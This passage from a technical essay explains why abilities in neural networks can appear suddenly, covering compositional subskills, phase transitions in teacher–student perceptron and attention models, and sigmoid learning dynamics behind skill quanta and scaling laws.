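The product is in the model when the network has to get n things right internally and writes down only the final result. Imagine a hundred numbered boxes, each containing the number of another box. The network has to start at box 17, follow the numbers for ten steps and name the last box, without writing down any box on the way. One wrong step leads to an unrelated box, and from then on the answer is no better than a guess. If each step succeeds with probability p, all n succeed with probability $P = p^n$. With V possible answers, the probability of the right one is P plus a lucky guess, which gives

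$$\text{loss} = -\ln\left(P + \frac{1-P}{V}\right).$$

The table compares the two cases for n = 10 and V = 100. Its values were calculated for illustration and do not come from any of the papers discussed here.

| Accuracy of each subskill | All ten succeed | Loss if all ten show in the output | Loss if only the final answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0006% | 12.04 | 4.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 6.93 | 4.51 |
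| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3.57 | 3.27 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Guessing among 100 options gives a loss of 4.61. As the subskills improve from 0.3 to 0.5, the loss in the last column stays near 4.61, while the summed loss falls by more than 5. Between 0.5 and 0.9, the loss in the last column drops to 1.04. A continuous loss can therefore stay flat and then fall even though every subskill improves smoothly. Replacing exact match with the log-probability of the answer would not reveal the early progress, because the output doesn't reflect it.

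The two loss columns agree at high accuracies but differ at low ones because guessing limits how high the loss can go. The loss starts to fall below this limit roughly where success on all the subskills becomes as likely as a lucky guess, at $p = V^{-1/n}$, which is 0.63 here. With fifty subskills it would be 0.91.

How sudden this looks depends on how fast p rises. In the invented family of models used above for exact match, p = 0.5 corresponded to 2.1 billion parameters and p = 0.9 to 90 billion. The loss would then fall from 4.51 to 1.04 as model size grew more than fortyfold, so the drop would start late but be gradual.

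The formula also assumes that the network gives the right answer the same probability on every question. Suppose instead that on each question either all ten steps work and the right answer gets probability 1, or something fails and every option gets 1/100. The average loss is then $(1-P)\ln V$, which is still 3.00 at p = 0.9 and 0.44 at p = 0.99, so the flat stretch lasts even longer. On real tasks, though, partial success usually lowers the loss. A network that gets the size of a sum right but not its last digits can rule out most wrong answers, so its loss starts to fall earlier.

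It is harder to explain why the subskills improve while the loss is flat. At p = 0.3, raising every subskill's accuracy by 0.01 lowers the final-answer loss by about 0.0002, compared with 0.33 for the summed loss. Training on final answers alone would teach the network almost nothing, so it must learn the subskills from something else. This is plausible for a language model, whose training data includes single steps in other texts, but not for a small network trained only on this task.

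### Do subskills succeed independently?

Both the toy model and the table assume that the chance of succeeding at several subskills together is the product of the chances of succeeding at each one. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested this for pairs. The researchers taught language models simple operations on strings of digits, such as shifting every digit one place to the left or swapping neighbouring digits. For each operation, they trained a block of 20 input vectors to place in front of the digits, and left the language model unchanged. They then put two blocks in front of the same input and asked for the result of applying both operations in order.

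For all 27 ordered pairs, on each of four models, accuracy on the combined task was significantly below the product of the separate accuracies. Combined accuracy averaged between 0.9% and 6.4%, although nearly all the operations worked well alone. When the model wrote down the result of the first operation and applied the second in a separate call, average accuracy was between 88% and 100%. Writing out the intermediate result means the model no longer has to combine the two operations internally, but it also gives the model more computation, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

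The results are also evidence against transitivity, the idea that if A combines with an old operation R, and R with B, then A should combine with B. The new operations combined almost perfectly with older operations that had appeared beside them in training, but failed to combine with each other. Some of this failure probably comes from the fragility of the learned blocks, since leaving a gap of 20 empty positions between a block and its input disabled 63 of the 66 blocks tested. Subskills that a network learns together in ordinary training may combine better.

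Dependence can also raise the success rate. Agents are language models that carry out long tasks step by step, and an agent that notices a mistake can still recover, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the product only as a baseline for them. But one mistake can also lead to others. From a manual review of failed runs, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimated that such chains of mistakes accounted for roughly 20% of failures on a test of general assistant tasks, 33% on simulated shopping and 48% on simulated housework. These estimates are rough because it is often a matter of opinion whether a given step was wrong.

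The strongest evidence that subskills depend on each other during training comes from arithmetic. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits, and treated each digit of the answer as a subskill. The networks learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, even when the training answers were written in reverse, with the units first. People work in the opposite order when they add, because carries move from right to left.

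Zhao and colleagues attribute this order to correlations in the data. Larger numbers have larger sums, so the first digit of one number gives some information about the thousands digit of the answer. No single input digit gives any information about the lower digits of the answer. An input digit helps predict the answer digit in its own column only when combined with the carry out of that column, which the network has to work out while learning the higher digits.

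To test this, they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. Accuracy on most of the lower digits then stayed near chance after hundreds of thousands of training steps. Random labels might have disrupted training in general, so in another run they kept the answers correct and left the thousands digit out of the loss. The error rate on the three lower digits again stayed near 90%, the same as guessing. In the toy model's terms, q for a lower digit is close to zero until the network has learned the higher ones.

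*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a similar "Domino effect", in which some skills start to improve just after others finish. If the network in the toy model can start on each subskill only after acquiring the previous one, and q is still 0.01, ten subskills take about 970 steps to reach the 50% point instead of 269, and a hundred take about 10,000 instead of 495. The delay now grows in proportion to n. The last subskill also largely determines the shape of the visible curve, as colour did in the diffusion experiment.

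The assumption that networks never lose a subskill also fails. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to identify the larger of two four-digit numbers, or to answer "equal" if they were the same. The networks first learned to compare the thousands digits, then got worse at it for a while as they learned when to answer "equal". *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) derives such reversals in a solvable model of concept learning. The model predicts that the loss on unseen combinations can fall, rise and fall again, and the paper confirmed the non-monotonic curve in a diffusion model.

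Interference can persist after training. When sorting four numbers, the networks sometimes produced a number that combined digits from two of the inputs. This happened in 6.63% of cases when two digit comparisons conflicted and in 3.61% when they agreed. The unusual order in which the networks learned addition persisted even in larger networks, including one with 100 million parameters and a billion-parameter language model that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on the same sums.

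A network can also learn every component perfectly and still fail to combine them. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) studies this in linear networks, which are simple enough that known equations describe their learning. Each network assigns every object a position and every relation a displacement. To learn that b stands in relation r to a, it adjusts these until a's position plus r's displacement equals b's position. Following two relations in a row then means adding two displacements.

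In one experiment, the networks learned two separate grids of objects that shared the same relations. The training facts fixed the shape of each grid but not the distance between them. On 80 questions about objects on different grids, the networks averaged at most one correct answer. Rydel then added a single fact linking an object on one grid to an object on the other. After 30,000 more passes through the training facts, networks with one, two and three layers averaged 77.8, 79.9 and 80.0 correct answers, respectively. Copies that trained for as long without the new fact still averaged less than one.

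Multiplying the component accuracies predicts a nearly perfect score before the networks learned the link, but the actual score was close to zero. The networks had already learned the components, but all 80 answers depended on the same missing distance, so they became available together. In 468 of 600 networks, learning the link also caused an error in at least one of the original facts, though all but one of these networks recovered. Rydel's theory covers only relations that add up in this way, and he leaves open whether it extends to nonlinear networks such as transformers.

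As the number of facts grows, the ability appears with the addition of one fact, but it appears much less abruptly during training. The median network with three layers took 2,250 passes to reach 72 correct answers, and the median network with one layer took 24,082. The average distance between the network's prediction and the right object shrank over the same period, but an answer counted as correct only once the right object was the nearest one.

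## Models in which the error itself jumps

The sudden rises in the last two sections came from multiplying smooth quantities together, either in the scoring rule or inside the network. Statistical physicists have studied models without such a product. In their best-known example, the score is the plain error rate on single yes-or-no questions, and it jumps in the large-size limit.

These models use a **teacher–student** setting. A fixed rule, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a network, the student, has to learn the rule from the labelled examples. Because theorists choose the teacher, they can calculate exactly how far the student is from the correct rule.

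### A perceptron with two-valued weights

A perceptron multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise. In the binary version, every weight of both teacher and student is +1 or −1, so there are $2^d$ possible students. The inputs are random numbers with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The student sees n examples, or α = n/d examples per weight. Géza Györgyi described a discontinuous transition to perfect performance in this model in 1990, as did *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, 1990).

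The order parameter is the overlap R between student and teacher, which is the average over all d weights of the student's weight times the teacher's corresponding weight. Identical perceptrons have R = 1, and perceptrons that agree on half their weights have R = 0. In general, a fraction (1+R)/2 of the student's weights match the teacher's.

A perceptron divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary. Two perceptrons disagree about the inputs that fall between their boundaries, which meet at an angle of arccos R. The student's error on a new input is therefore

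$$\varepsilon = \frac{\arccos R}{\pi}.$$

A student with 85% of its weights right (R = 0.7) mislabels about 25% of new inputs. This error rate is the fraction of single labels that are wrong, so it doesn't depend on getting every part of a long answer right or on passing a cutoff. It is a continuous function of R, so it can jump only if R does.

### Counting the students that fit the data

*Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, gives a short argument for the jump. It counts the surviving students, those that label all n training examples correctly, at each level of overlap.

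A student with overlap R has a share (1−R)/2 of its weights wrong, and these can be any of the d weights. For large d, the number of such students is approximately

$$\exp\left(d\,H\!\left(\tfrac{1+R}{2}\right)\right), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Each of them labels one random example correctly with probability 1−ε, and n = αd independent examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{\alpha d}$. Multiplying the two expressions gives the expected number of survivors, exp(d g(R)), where

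$$g(R) = H\!\left(\tfrac{1+R}{2}\right) + \alpha \ln\!\left(1 - \frac{\arccos R}{\pi}\right).$$

The first term measures how many students there are and the second how quickly examples eliminate them. The expected number of survivors grows exponentially with d if g(R) is positive and shrinks exponentially if it is negative. The last column of the table gives the value of α at which g(R) reaches zero.

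| Overlap R | Weights right | Error ε | H | Examples per weight at which g(R) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.33 | 0.562 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 0.25 | 0.423 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.14 | 0.199 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 0.045 | 0.031 | 0.68 |

Students with R = 0 are the most numerous, but they make so many mistakes that one example per weight eliminates them. Students very close to the teacher make few mistakes, but there are so few of them that they disappear even earlier. Students with R near 0.7 last the longest, until α is about 1.448.

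At α = 1.2, g is positive only for students with errors between about 0.12 and 0.43. The range narrows to 0.19 to 0.32 at α = 1.4, and closes at an error of 0.25 when α = 1.448. Beyond that point the only student left is the teacher, so the bound on the error of any student that fits all the examples jumps from 0.25 to 0.

A student that is almost right still gets some examples wrong. In a perceptron with 10,000 weights, the formula for ε gives a student with one wrong weight an error of about 0.0064. This is much more than one in 10,000, because near R = 1 the error grows with the square root of the share of wrong weights. On 14,000 examples the student would make about 89 mistakes on average, so its chance of making none is about $e^{-89}$. There are only 10,000 such students, so almost certainly none of them fits all the examples.

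The drop is already steep at moderate sizes. With d = 1,000 and R = 0.7, exp(d g) falls from about a million after 1,400 examples to about one four-millionth after 1,500 (ignoring factors that change more slowly than exponentially).

Standard learning theory uses a cruder count, which doesn't predict the jump. It treats all students with an error above ε as if their error were exactly ε, which leads to a bound of about (ln 2)/α. This bound falls smoothly as α grows and is still 0.46 at α = 1.5. Haussler and colleagues get the jump by counting the students at each error level separately.

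### Why the true threshold is lower

The value 1.448, which Haussler and colleagues credit to earlier work by Gardner and Derrida, is only an upper limit on the true threshold. The probability that any wrong student survives can't exceed the expected number of wrong survivors, so when that number is tiny, there are almost certainly none. But a large expected number doesn't imply that wrong survivors are likely. Suppose one training set in $e^{0.1d}$ leaves $e^{0.2d}$ wrong survivors and all the others leave none. The average is then $e^{0.1d}$, which is enormous for large d, although a typical training set leaves none. Haussler and colleagues therefore warn that a jump in their bound need not mean a jump in the true error.

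In this model the true error jumps. Physicists first calculated the threshold with the replica method, which averages over training sets by considering several copies of the student at once. The method uses steps that nobody could justify rigorously. Haussler and colleagues quote a threshold of 1.245 from it and report that this fits the results of computer searches through every possible student, for perceptrons with up to 32 weights.

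Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* that the replica formula is correct for a broad class of models that includes this one. They evaluated the formula numerically and put the threshold at about 1.249. The last digits of that value depend on the numerical work, which the proof does not cover.

Counting bits helps to explain the threshold of 1.249 examples per weight. Picking out one teacher among $2^d$ takes $d$ bits, and a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so perfect performance requires at least one example per weight. More are needed because a label carries less than one bit once the student can partly predict it. At the threshold, the labels have supplied a total of one bit per weight, an average of 0.80 bits per label.

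Solving the equations numerically also gives the size of the jump. Just below the threshold, a randomly chosen survivor has an error of about 0.26. The best possible prediction, a majority vote among all survivors, has an error of about 0.19. Just above the threshold, both errors are zero.

### Enough data, but no fast way to use it

Above α = 1.249 the examples determine the teacher. Checking every student would find it, but even a perceptron with only 100 weights has about $10^{30}$ possible students. Barbier and colleagues analysed a faster method called generalized approximate message passing (GAMP). In each of many rounds, it compares the labels implied by its estimates of the weights with the real labels, then corrects the estimates.

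In the large-size limit, one number, the overlap between GAMP's estimates and the teacher's weights, describes the algorithm's progress. A fixed formula gives the overlap after each round from the overlap before it. Starting from near zero, the overlap rises until it reaches a value that the formula leaves unchanged. If that value is below 1, GAMP stops there with a substantial error. The stopping value below 1 disappears when α reaches about 1.493, and for larger α the overlap rises to 1.

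GAMP's error therefore jumps too, but at 1.493 instead of 1.249. Barbier and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the hard phase. They knew of no efficient algorithm that does better there and tended to conjecture that none exists, but they left the question open. They also report that an early replica calculation had already produced 1.493, but without an interpretation.

The hard phase exists because the poor solution remains locally stable after it stops being the best one, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Physicists call such a state metastable. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that, for intermediate amounts of data, a metastable state exists alongside one with perfect performance.

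The competition is easiest to calculate when training is very noisy, a case that *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes. Suppose that training ends at each student with a probability proportional to exp(−β × number of training mistakes), where a small β means a lot of noise. If β is very small and examples are plentiful, only the product a = αβ matters. The logarithm of the probability of ending at overlap R, divided by d, is then, up to a constant,

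$$H\!\left(\tfrac{1+R}{2}\right) - a\,\frac{\arccos R}{\pi}.$$

This curve has a peak of 0 at R = 1, the perfect student, and for moderate a it has a second peak at a lower overlap. The second peak is higher until a reaches about 1.70, where its students still have an error of 0.30. Beyond 1.70 the peak at R = 1 is higher, but the second peak doesn't vanish until a reaches about 2.08. Between these values, training that changes only a few weights at a time can stay at the second peak for a very long time.

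The peak at R = 1 exists for every positive a, so a student that has matched the teacher can continue to match it even when later training uses fewer examples than it first needed. This dependence on history, called hysteresis, is typical of first-order transitions. It also means that the threshold seen in an experiment depends on the training method as well as the data.

### What the jump depends on

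The jump disappears when the weights can take any value. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that if the training error is also smooth, the error on new examples eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of training examples.

The same kind of average count shows why the error declines smoothly when weights are continuous. Continuous weights allow students arbitrarily close to the teacher, and the logarithm of their volume at overlap R, per weight, is ½ ln(1−R²). This falls to minus infinity at R = 1, so the perfect student no longer has a separate peak. The only peak moves towards R = 1 as data accumulates, and the error is about 1/α when α is large. Barbier and colleagues confirmed the smooth decline for a perceptron in which most weights are zero and the rest are Gaussian. There, GAMP achieved the best possible error at every α, so there was no hard phase either.

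A jump can also occur with continuous weights. In another of Barbier and colleagues' examples, half the weights are zero and half Gaussian, and the student sees only the absolute value of the weighted sum. Perfect learning becomes possible at α = 0.5, and GAMP achieves it above about 0.90. The continuous weights can be recovered perfectly only because the outputs are free of noise. In a noisy linear version, Barbier and colleagues found a sharp transition when the noise was small and none when it was larger.

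The most extreme case in the paper is the "symmetric door", a perceptron with binary weights that outputs +1 if its weighted sum is far from zero in either direction and −1 otherwise. With a cutoff that makes both labels equally common, the best possible student does no better than guessing until α = 1, then makes no mistakes. The labels are unpredictable until the jump, so each carries a full bit, and the threshold equals the minimum set by the information count. GAMP does no better than guessing until α is about 1.36 and becomes perfect at about 1.566. An ordinary neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately and needed far more examples.

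The shape of the curve can also depend on the rule to be learned. Haussler and colleagues consider students whose inputs are N random variables, each 0 or 1. A student answers "yes" when all the variables on some list are 1. If the right rule is "always yes", each example rules out every list containing a variable that is 0 in that example, so about half of the remaining variables drop out each time. With a thousand variables, about ten examples eliminate nearly all the wrong rules. When the number of examples is measured in units of log₂ N, the error of the worst surviving rule jumps from 1 to 0. If the right rule is "always no", the bound on the error falls gradually, even though the possible rules and the inputs are the same.

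All these calculations assume that some student can reproduce the teacher exactly. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) found that when no student can, the simpler approximations, including the average count, generally fail to predict the shape of the learning curve. Few real tasks have a rule that the network can represent perfectly, so the fall to zero error is probably the least realistic part of the binary perceptron.

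### An attention layer with two solutions

A perceptron is far simpler than a language model, but *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar switch in a single attention layer. For each token in a sentence, the layer assigns a weight to every token and outputs the weighted average.

In the case they studied most closely, a sentence has two tokens, each a list of d independent Gaussian numbers. The teacher replaces each token with a weighted average of both, using the weights

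$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,x\,q_* q_*^{\top} x^{\top}\right) + \omega A.$$

Here x holds the two tokens, q* is a fixed random vector that the student isn't given, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The first part depends on the tokens' content, so Cui and colleagues call it semantic. The matrix A depends only on the tokens' positions. In the main experiments, A gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other, and ω = 0.3.

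If the tokens' inner products with q*, divided by √d, are 1 for the first token and −1 for the second, the softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.88 on itself, and the teacher's total weight is 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.80. In a sentence where both values are 1, the softmax gives 0.5 and the total is 0.53. A student that ignored the tokens' content would have to use the same weight in both sentences.

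The student is also an attention layer, with a single trainable vector q in place of q*. It adds a fixed position marker p to each token (+1 to every number in the first token and −1 to every number in the second). Training adjusts q to minimise the squared error on n sentences plus a small penalty on large weights. Cui and colleagues then let n and d grow to infinity, again with α = n/d fixed, while keeping the sentence length constant.

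Two order parameters describe the result. θ is the overlap between q and the teacher's vector q*, and m is the overlap between q and the position marker. The equations have two important solutions, and each corresponds to a minimum of the training loss.

At the positional minimum, m is nonzero and θ is zero, so the student's attention depends partly on where the tokens are, and the student has learned nothing about q*. At the semantic minimum, θ is nonzero and m is zero, so attention depends on what the tokens contain. The positional minimum has the lower training loss below a threshold α_c, and the semantic minimum has the lower loss above it. The global minimum therefore switches abruptly from one mechanism to the other at α_c.

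The positional solution wins when data is scarce, plausibly because the position marker is the same in every sentence and built into the student, whereas q* consists of d unknown numbers. Estimating them takes a number of examples proportional to d. The threshold also rises with ω, because a larger ω makes the semantic part of the teacher's output weaker and harder to detect.

Cui and colleagues tested these predictions by training networks with d = 1,000 using gradient descent, averaging over 24 runs at each setting. The measured overlaps and errors agreed well with the theory. The difference in training loss between the two minima changed sign at the predicted threshold, and the mean squared error on new sentences dropped noticeably there.

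They also trained a simpler student that multiplies the two tokens by a fixed table of four numbers, so it can only use position. Below α_c, this student had a lower test error than the attention layer. The attention layer did better only above another threshold, which was at or above α_c in every setting they tried. Switching to the semantic mechanism therefore doesn't immediately make the attention layer better than the simpler student.

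### A kink in the training loss and a jump in the test error

The training loss is continuous at α_c, even though the solution jumps. The loss at each of the two minima changes smoothly with α, and the global minimum is the one with the lower loss. The two losses are equal at α_c, where the global minimum switches from one to the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training loss is 0.10 + 0.04α at the positional minimum and 0.13 + 0.02α at the semantic one. The two losses cross at α = 1.5, where both equal 0.16. The lowest possible training loss is continuous there but has a kink, because its slope changes from 0.04 to 0.02.

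The test error can jump even though the training loss is continuous, because training doesn't minimise the test error directly, and two solutions that fit the training set equally well can perform differently on new sentences. If the test error at the crossing is 0.08 for the positional solution and 0.05 for the semantic one, it drops abruptly by 0.03. Someone who plotted only the training loss might miss the transition.

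The binary perceptron also has a kink, in the logarithm of the number of survivors divided by the number of weights. This quantity falls continuously to zero at α = 1.249 and then stays there. The training error has no kink, because it is zero for every survivor on both sides of the threshold. The error on new examples jumps at the threshold.

Two mechanisms can solve a task about equally well, so a switch between them need not change the test error much. Cui and colleagues give an example with a small transformer that counts how often each letter occurs in a sequence, so that A, B, B, C, A, B becomes 2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3. They fixed some weights at zero during training to produce one network that relied on position and another in which identical letters attended to each other. Both reached nearly 100% accuracy, and each kept its mechanism when training continued with those weights free to change.

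### From the global minimum to a trained network

Cui and colleagues' threshold applies to the global minimum, which training may not find. In their main experiments, they reached the semantic minimum by starting gradient descent at q*, the vector the student is supposed to learn, and the positional minimum by starting at the position marker.

They also tried random starts with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. With d = 100, training could end at either minimum. In larger networks it reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and in many runs it reached neither. A network could therefore keep using position well beyond α_c, just as GAMP keeps a poor solution in the perceptron's hard phase. The paper left open whether any training method reliably finds the better minimum from a random start.

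The mathematical support is also weaker than for the perceptron. The derivation assumes that a version of GAMP converges for this layer, which Cui and colleagues believe but haven't proved. A separate replica calculation gives the same equations. The researchers found no solution with a lower training loss than the two described here, but they didn't rule one out.

The switch doesn't seem to depend on the fine details of the layer. In further experiments by Cui and colleagues, correlating the two tokens appeared to move the transition to larger α. The semantic solution also needed more data when the two sides of the attention score used separate vectors, as in real transformers. Applying a trainable matrix to the tokens before averaging made little difference. A student with two trainable vectors instead of one showed a noisier transition. All these versions still have one layer and random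 Gaussian tokens, whereas words in real text follow grammar and depend on each other over long distances.

These jumps are also hard to compare with published emergence curves because the horizontal axes differ. Each value of α corresponds to the end result of training on a different amount of data, so neither model predicts a jump during a single training run, where the loss can fall steeply but still continuously. α doesn't correspond to model size either. In both models, d is both the input size and the number of weights the student has to find, so a larger student also faces a larger task. Increasing d with the same number of examples lowers α and can take the student back below the threshold, whereas in most published emergence curves the task stays the same and larger models do better.

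## Steep but continuous drops in loss, and the smooth totals they add up to

Within one training run, the loss can stay nearly flat for thousands of steps and then fall within a few hundred. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) solves a model in which this happens. The loss on each skill, measured as plain squared error, falls steeply but continuously, and the total over many skills looks smooth.

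### A task made of many parity problems

In a sparse parity problem, the input is a string of bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones in a few fixed positions is even or odd. The learner sees only inputs and answers, so it must work out which positions matter. Flipping the bit in any one of these positions reverses the answer, so knowing only some of them doesn't help predict it.

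The multitask version comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues' *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). It mixes many parity problems, and control bits at the front of the input indicate which one applies. For example, problem 1 might use positions 1, 2 and 4 of the task bits, and problem 2 positions 2, 3 and 4. If the task bits are 110100, the answer is "odd" when the control bits select problem 1 (whose bits are 1, 1 and 1) and "even" when they select problem 2 (whose bits are 1, 0 and 1).

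Nam and colleagues treat each problem as a skill. The right output is +S for "even" and −S for "odd", where S is a fixed scale. The share of examples that need skill k follows a power law, proportional to $1/k^{\alpha+1}$, so some skills come up far more often than others.

Their model has a large head start over a real network, because it already contains a function $g_k$ for each skill. This function gives the correct sign when the control bits select skill k, and 0 otherwise. The model only has to learn how strongly to use it. Its output is

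$$f = \sum_k a_k b_k\, g_k,$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are trainable numbers that stand for the weights in two successive layers. The product $R_k = a_k b_k$ is the **skill strength**. It is 0 if the model ignores the skill and S if the model has mastered it. The loss on examples of that skill is

$$\text{skill loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}(S-R_k)^2.$$

This loss has no cutoff and doesn't require several answers to be right at once. Each input belongs to one skill, so the skills can't interfere with each other.

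### Why two factors produce a plateau

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. The effect of a depends on the size of b, and the other way round. For a skill with frequency p, learning rate η and very small steps, this gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta p\, b\,(S-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \eta p\, a\,(S-ab).$$

If a and b start equal and positive, they stay equal, and the equation for their product R is

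$$\frac{dR}{dt} = 2\eta p\, R\,(S-R).$$

Early in training R is tiny, so R grows slowly even though nearly all the error remains. As a grows it speeds up b, which speeds up a in turn. Growth is fastest at R = S/2 and then slows as the error runs out. The solution is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$\frac{R(t)}{S} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{S}{R(0)}-1\right)e^{-2\eta p S t}}.$$

Nam and colleagues also replace the product $a_k b_k$ with a single weight $w_k$ and keep the same skill functions. The speed of learning then depends only on the remaining error, so $w/S = 1-e^{-\eta p t}$. The table compares the two models for S = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001 in the product model, with time in units of 1/(ηp).

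| Time | Strength, single weight | Loss left, single weight | Strength, product | Loss left, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 14% | 0.007 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.8% | 0.05 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.2% | 0.29 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.03% | 0.75 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.005% | 0.96 | 0.2% |

The single-weight model learns fastest at the very beginning and has no plateau. Both models are trained on the same task with the same squared error, so the plateau and the steep fall come from the product of parameters, not from the score.

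If a and b were subskills that each improved at a constant rate, their product would grow with the square of time. Here the size of each factor sets how fast the other grows, so the product grows exponentially from a small start. A smaller start lengthens the plateau but not the rise, so the relative width of the rise depends on the initial weights. With a starting strength of 0.000001 instead of 0.001, the skill reaches half strength at 6.9 instead of 3.45, while the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2.

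Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) had derived the equation more than a decade earlier, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, for linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network only multiplies its input by one matrix and then another, but its learning curve isn't linear because the two matrices multiply each other. Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns and showed that, from suitable starting weights, the network learns each pattern along its own sigmoid. The time to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength.

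In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely. A nonlinear network on the same task did too, though the researchers warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

The plateau in these networks lies near a saddle, the point where a and b are both zero. The gradient vanishes there, but a small push in the right direction starts a steady descent. Unlike the binary perceptron's metastable state, the plateau has no barrier to cross, and Saxe and colleagues note that the network has no local minima apart from the best solution. R therefore rises throughout the plateau, and anyone who could read the two weights would see progress long before the loss changed much.

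### Fitting a trained network

A real network has to learn the skill functions itself. To test how much this matters, Nam and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden nodes on five parity skills. Each skill used three of the 32 task bits, and α was 0.6, so the frequency of the $k$th skill fell as $1/k^{1.6}$.

Multiplying every skill function by a constant B between 0 and 1 represents the extra work of discovery and multiplies the speed of learning by B². A network trained on a single skill gave B² = 1/22, so it learned about 22 times more slowly than the model with ready-made functions. With that value fixed, the model predicted when each of the five skills would appear. Learning time is proportional to 1/p, so the second skill takes about three times as long as the first, and the fifth takes about 13 times as long ($5^{1.6}$). A transformer trained with α = 0.9 also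 acquired its kth skill at a time proportional to $k^{1.9}$.

The model fits the timing of the rise better than its shape. The networks take longer than the model to reach full strength, because a network needs several hidden neurons to compute one parity, and each neuron follows its own sigmoid. In a three-neuron example in the paper, two neurons finish at similar times and the third takes about twice as long.

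For network size, the fitted number was four hidden nodes per skill. The model assigns nodes to skills strictly in order of frequency, so a network with ten nodes should master the first two skills, reach half strength on the third and learn none of the others. Real networks followed this order less strictly. In nine of ten runs at this width, the third skill reached between 0.52 and 0.92 of full strength, though in one of these nine the network barely learned the second skill. In the remaining run, the network did not learn the third skill at all but brought the fourth to 0.78.

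### An infinite slope without a jump

The original model could learn a skill from a single example, because the skill function is built in. To make it need more, Nam and colleagues split each skill function into $D_c$ independent components, whose weights the model has to learn separately. A fit to a network with one skill gave $D_c$ = 800. If the training set contains d examples of a skill, with d below $D_c$, their formula for its strength at the end of training is

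$$\frac{R}{S} = 1-\sqrt{1-\frac{d}{D_c}}.$$

With 400 examples the strength is 0.29, with 600 it is 0.50, and with 792 it is 0.90. The last eight examples add as much as the first 152. The slope of the curve is

$$\frac{1}{2D_c\sqrt{1-d/D_c}},$$

which grows without limit as d approaches $D_c$. Even so, the curve doesn't jump, because the strength approaches S continuously. The final example raises it by $1/\sqrt{D_c}$ of its full value, which is 0.035 for $D_c$ = 800 and only 0.0035 for $D_c$ = 80,000. At a true jump, the gain would stay the same size however large $D_c$ became.

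The infinite slope rests on a doubtful step, however. The calculation in the paper's appendix gives a skill loss on new inputs that falls in a straight line,

$$\text{skill loss} = \frac{S^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{d}{D_c}\right).$$

The square root appears only when Nam and colleagues convert this loss into a strength with the formula ½(S−R)². That formula assumes the output is an exact multiple of the skill function. A model that has seen too few examples also produces output unrelated to the skill, which adds to the loss.

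The paper defines strength for a general network as the average of the output times the skill function, and the same calculation then gives R/S = d/$D_c$. At 400 examples, the strength is 0.5. The missing half adds 0.25 to the squared error (in units of S²) and the stray output adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5, which matches the straight line. The strength rises steadily up to the threshold, where its slope changes abruptly from 1/$D_c$ to zero.

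The trained networks changed even more abruptly than the square-root formula predicts, and learned almost nothing from a few examples. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise in the common skills. The steep change as the amount of data increases therefore seems to be real, but this formula doesn't explain it.

### How steep drops add up to a smooth curve

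Michaud and colleagues proposed that language models learn in this way on a huge scale. They call the basic skills quanta and make three assumptions: a network has either learned a quantum or not, it learns the most useful ones first, and the frequencies of use follow a power law. If an unlearned skill costs one unit of loss whenever an example needs it, and a learned skill costs nothing, the loss after n skills is the total frequency of the rest:

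$$L_n = \sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha} \quad \text{for large } n.$$

The table shows this calculation for α = 0.6 and an unlimited number of skills. Time is measured in multiples of the time it takes to learn the first skill.

| Skills learned | Training time | Loss left | Share of that loss removed by the next skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 56% | 26% |
| 10 | 40 | 18% | 5% |
| 100 | 1,600 | 4.6% | 0.6% |
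| 1,000 | 63,000 | 1.2% | 0.06% |

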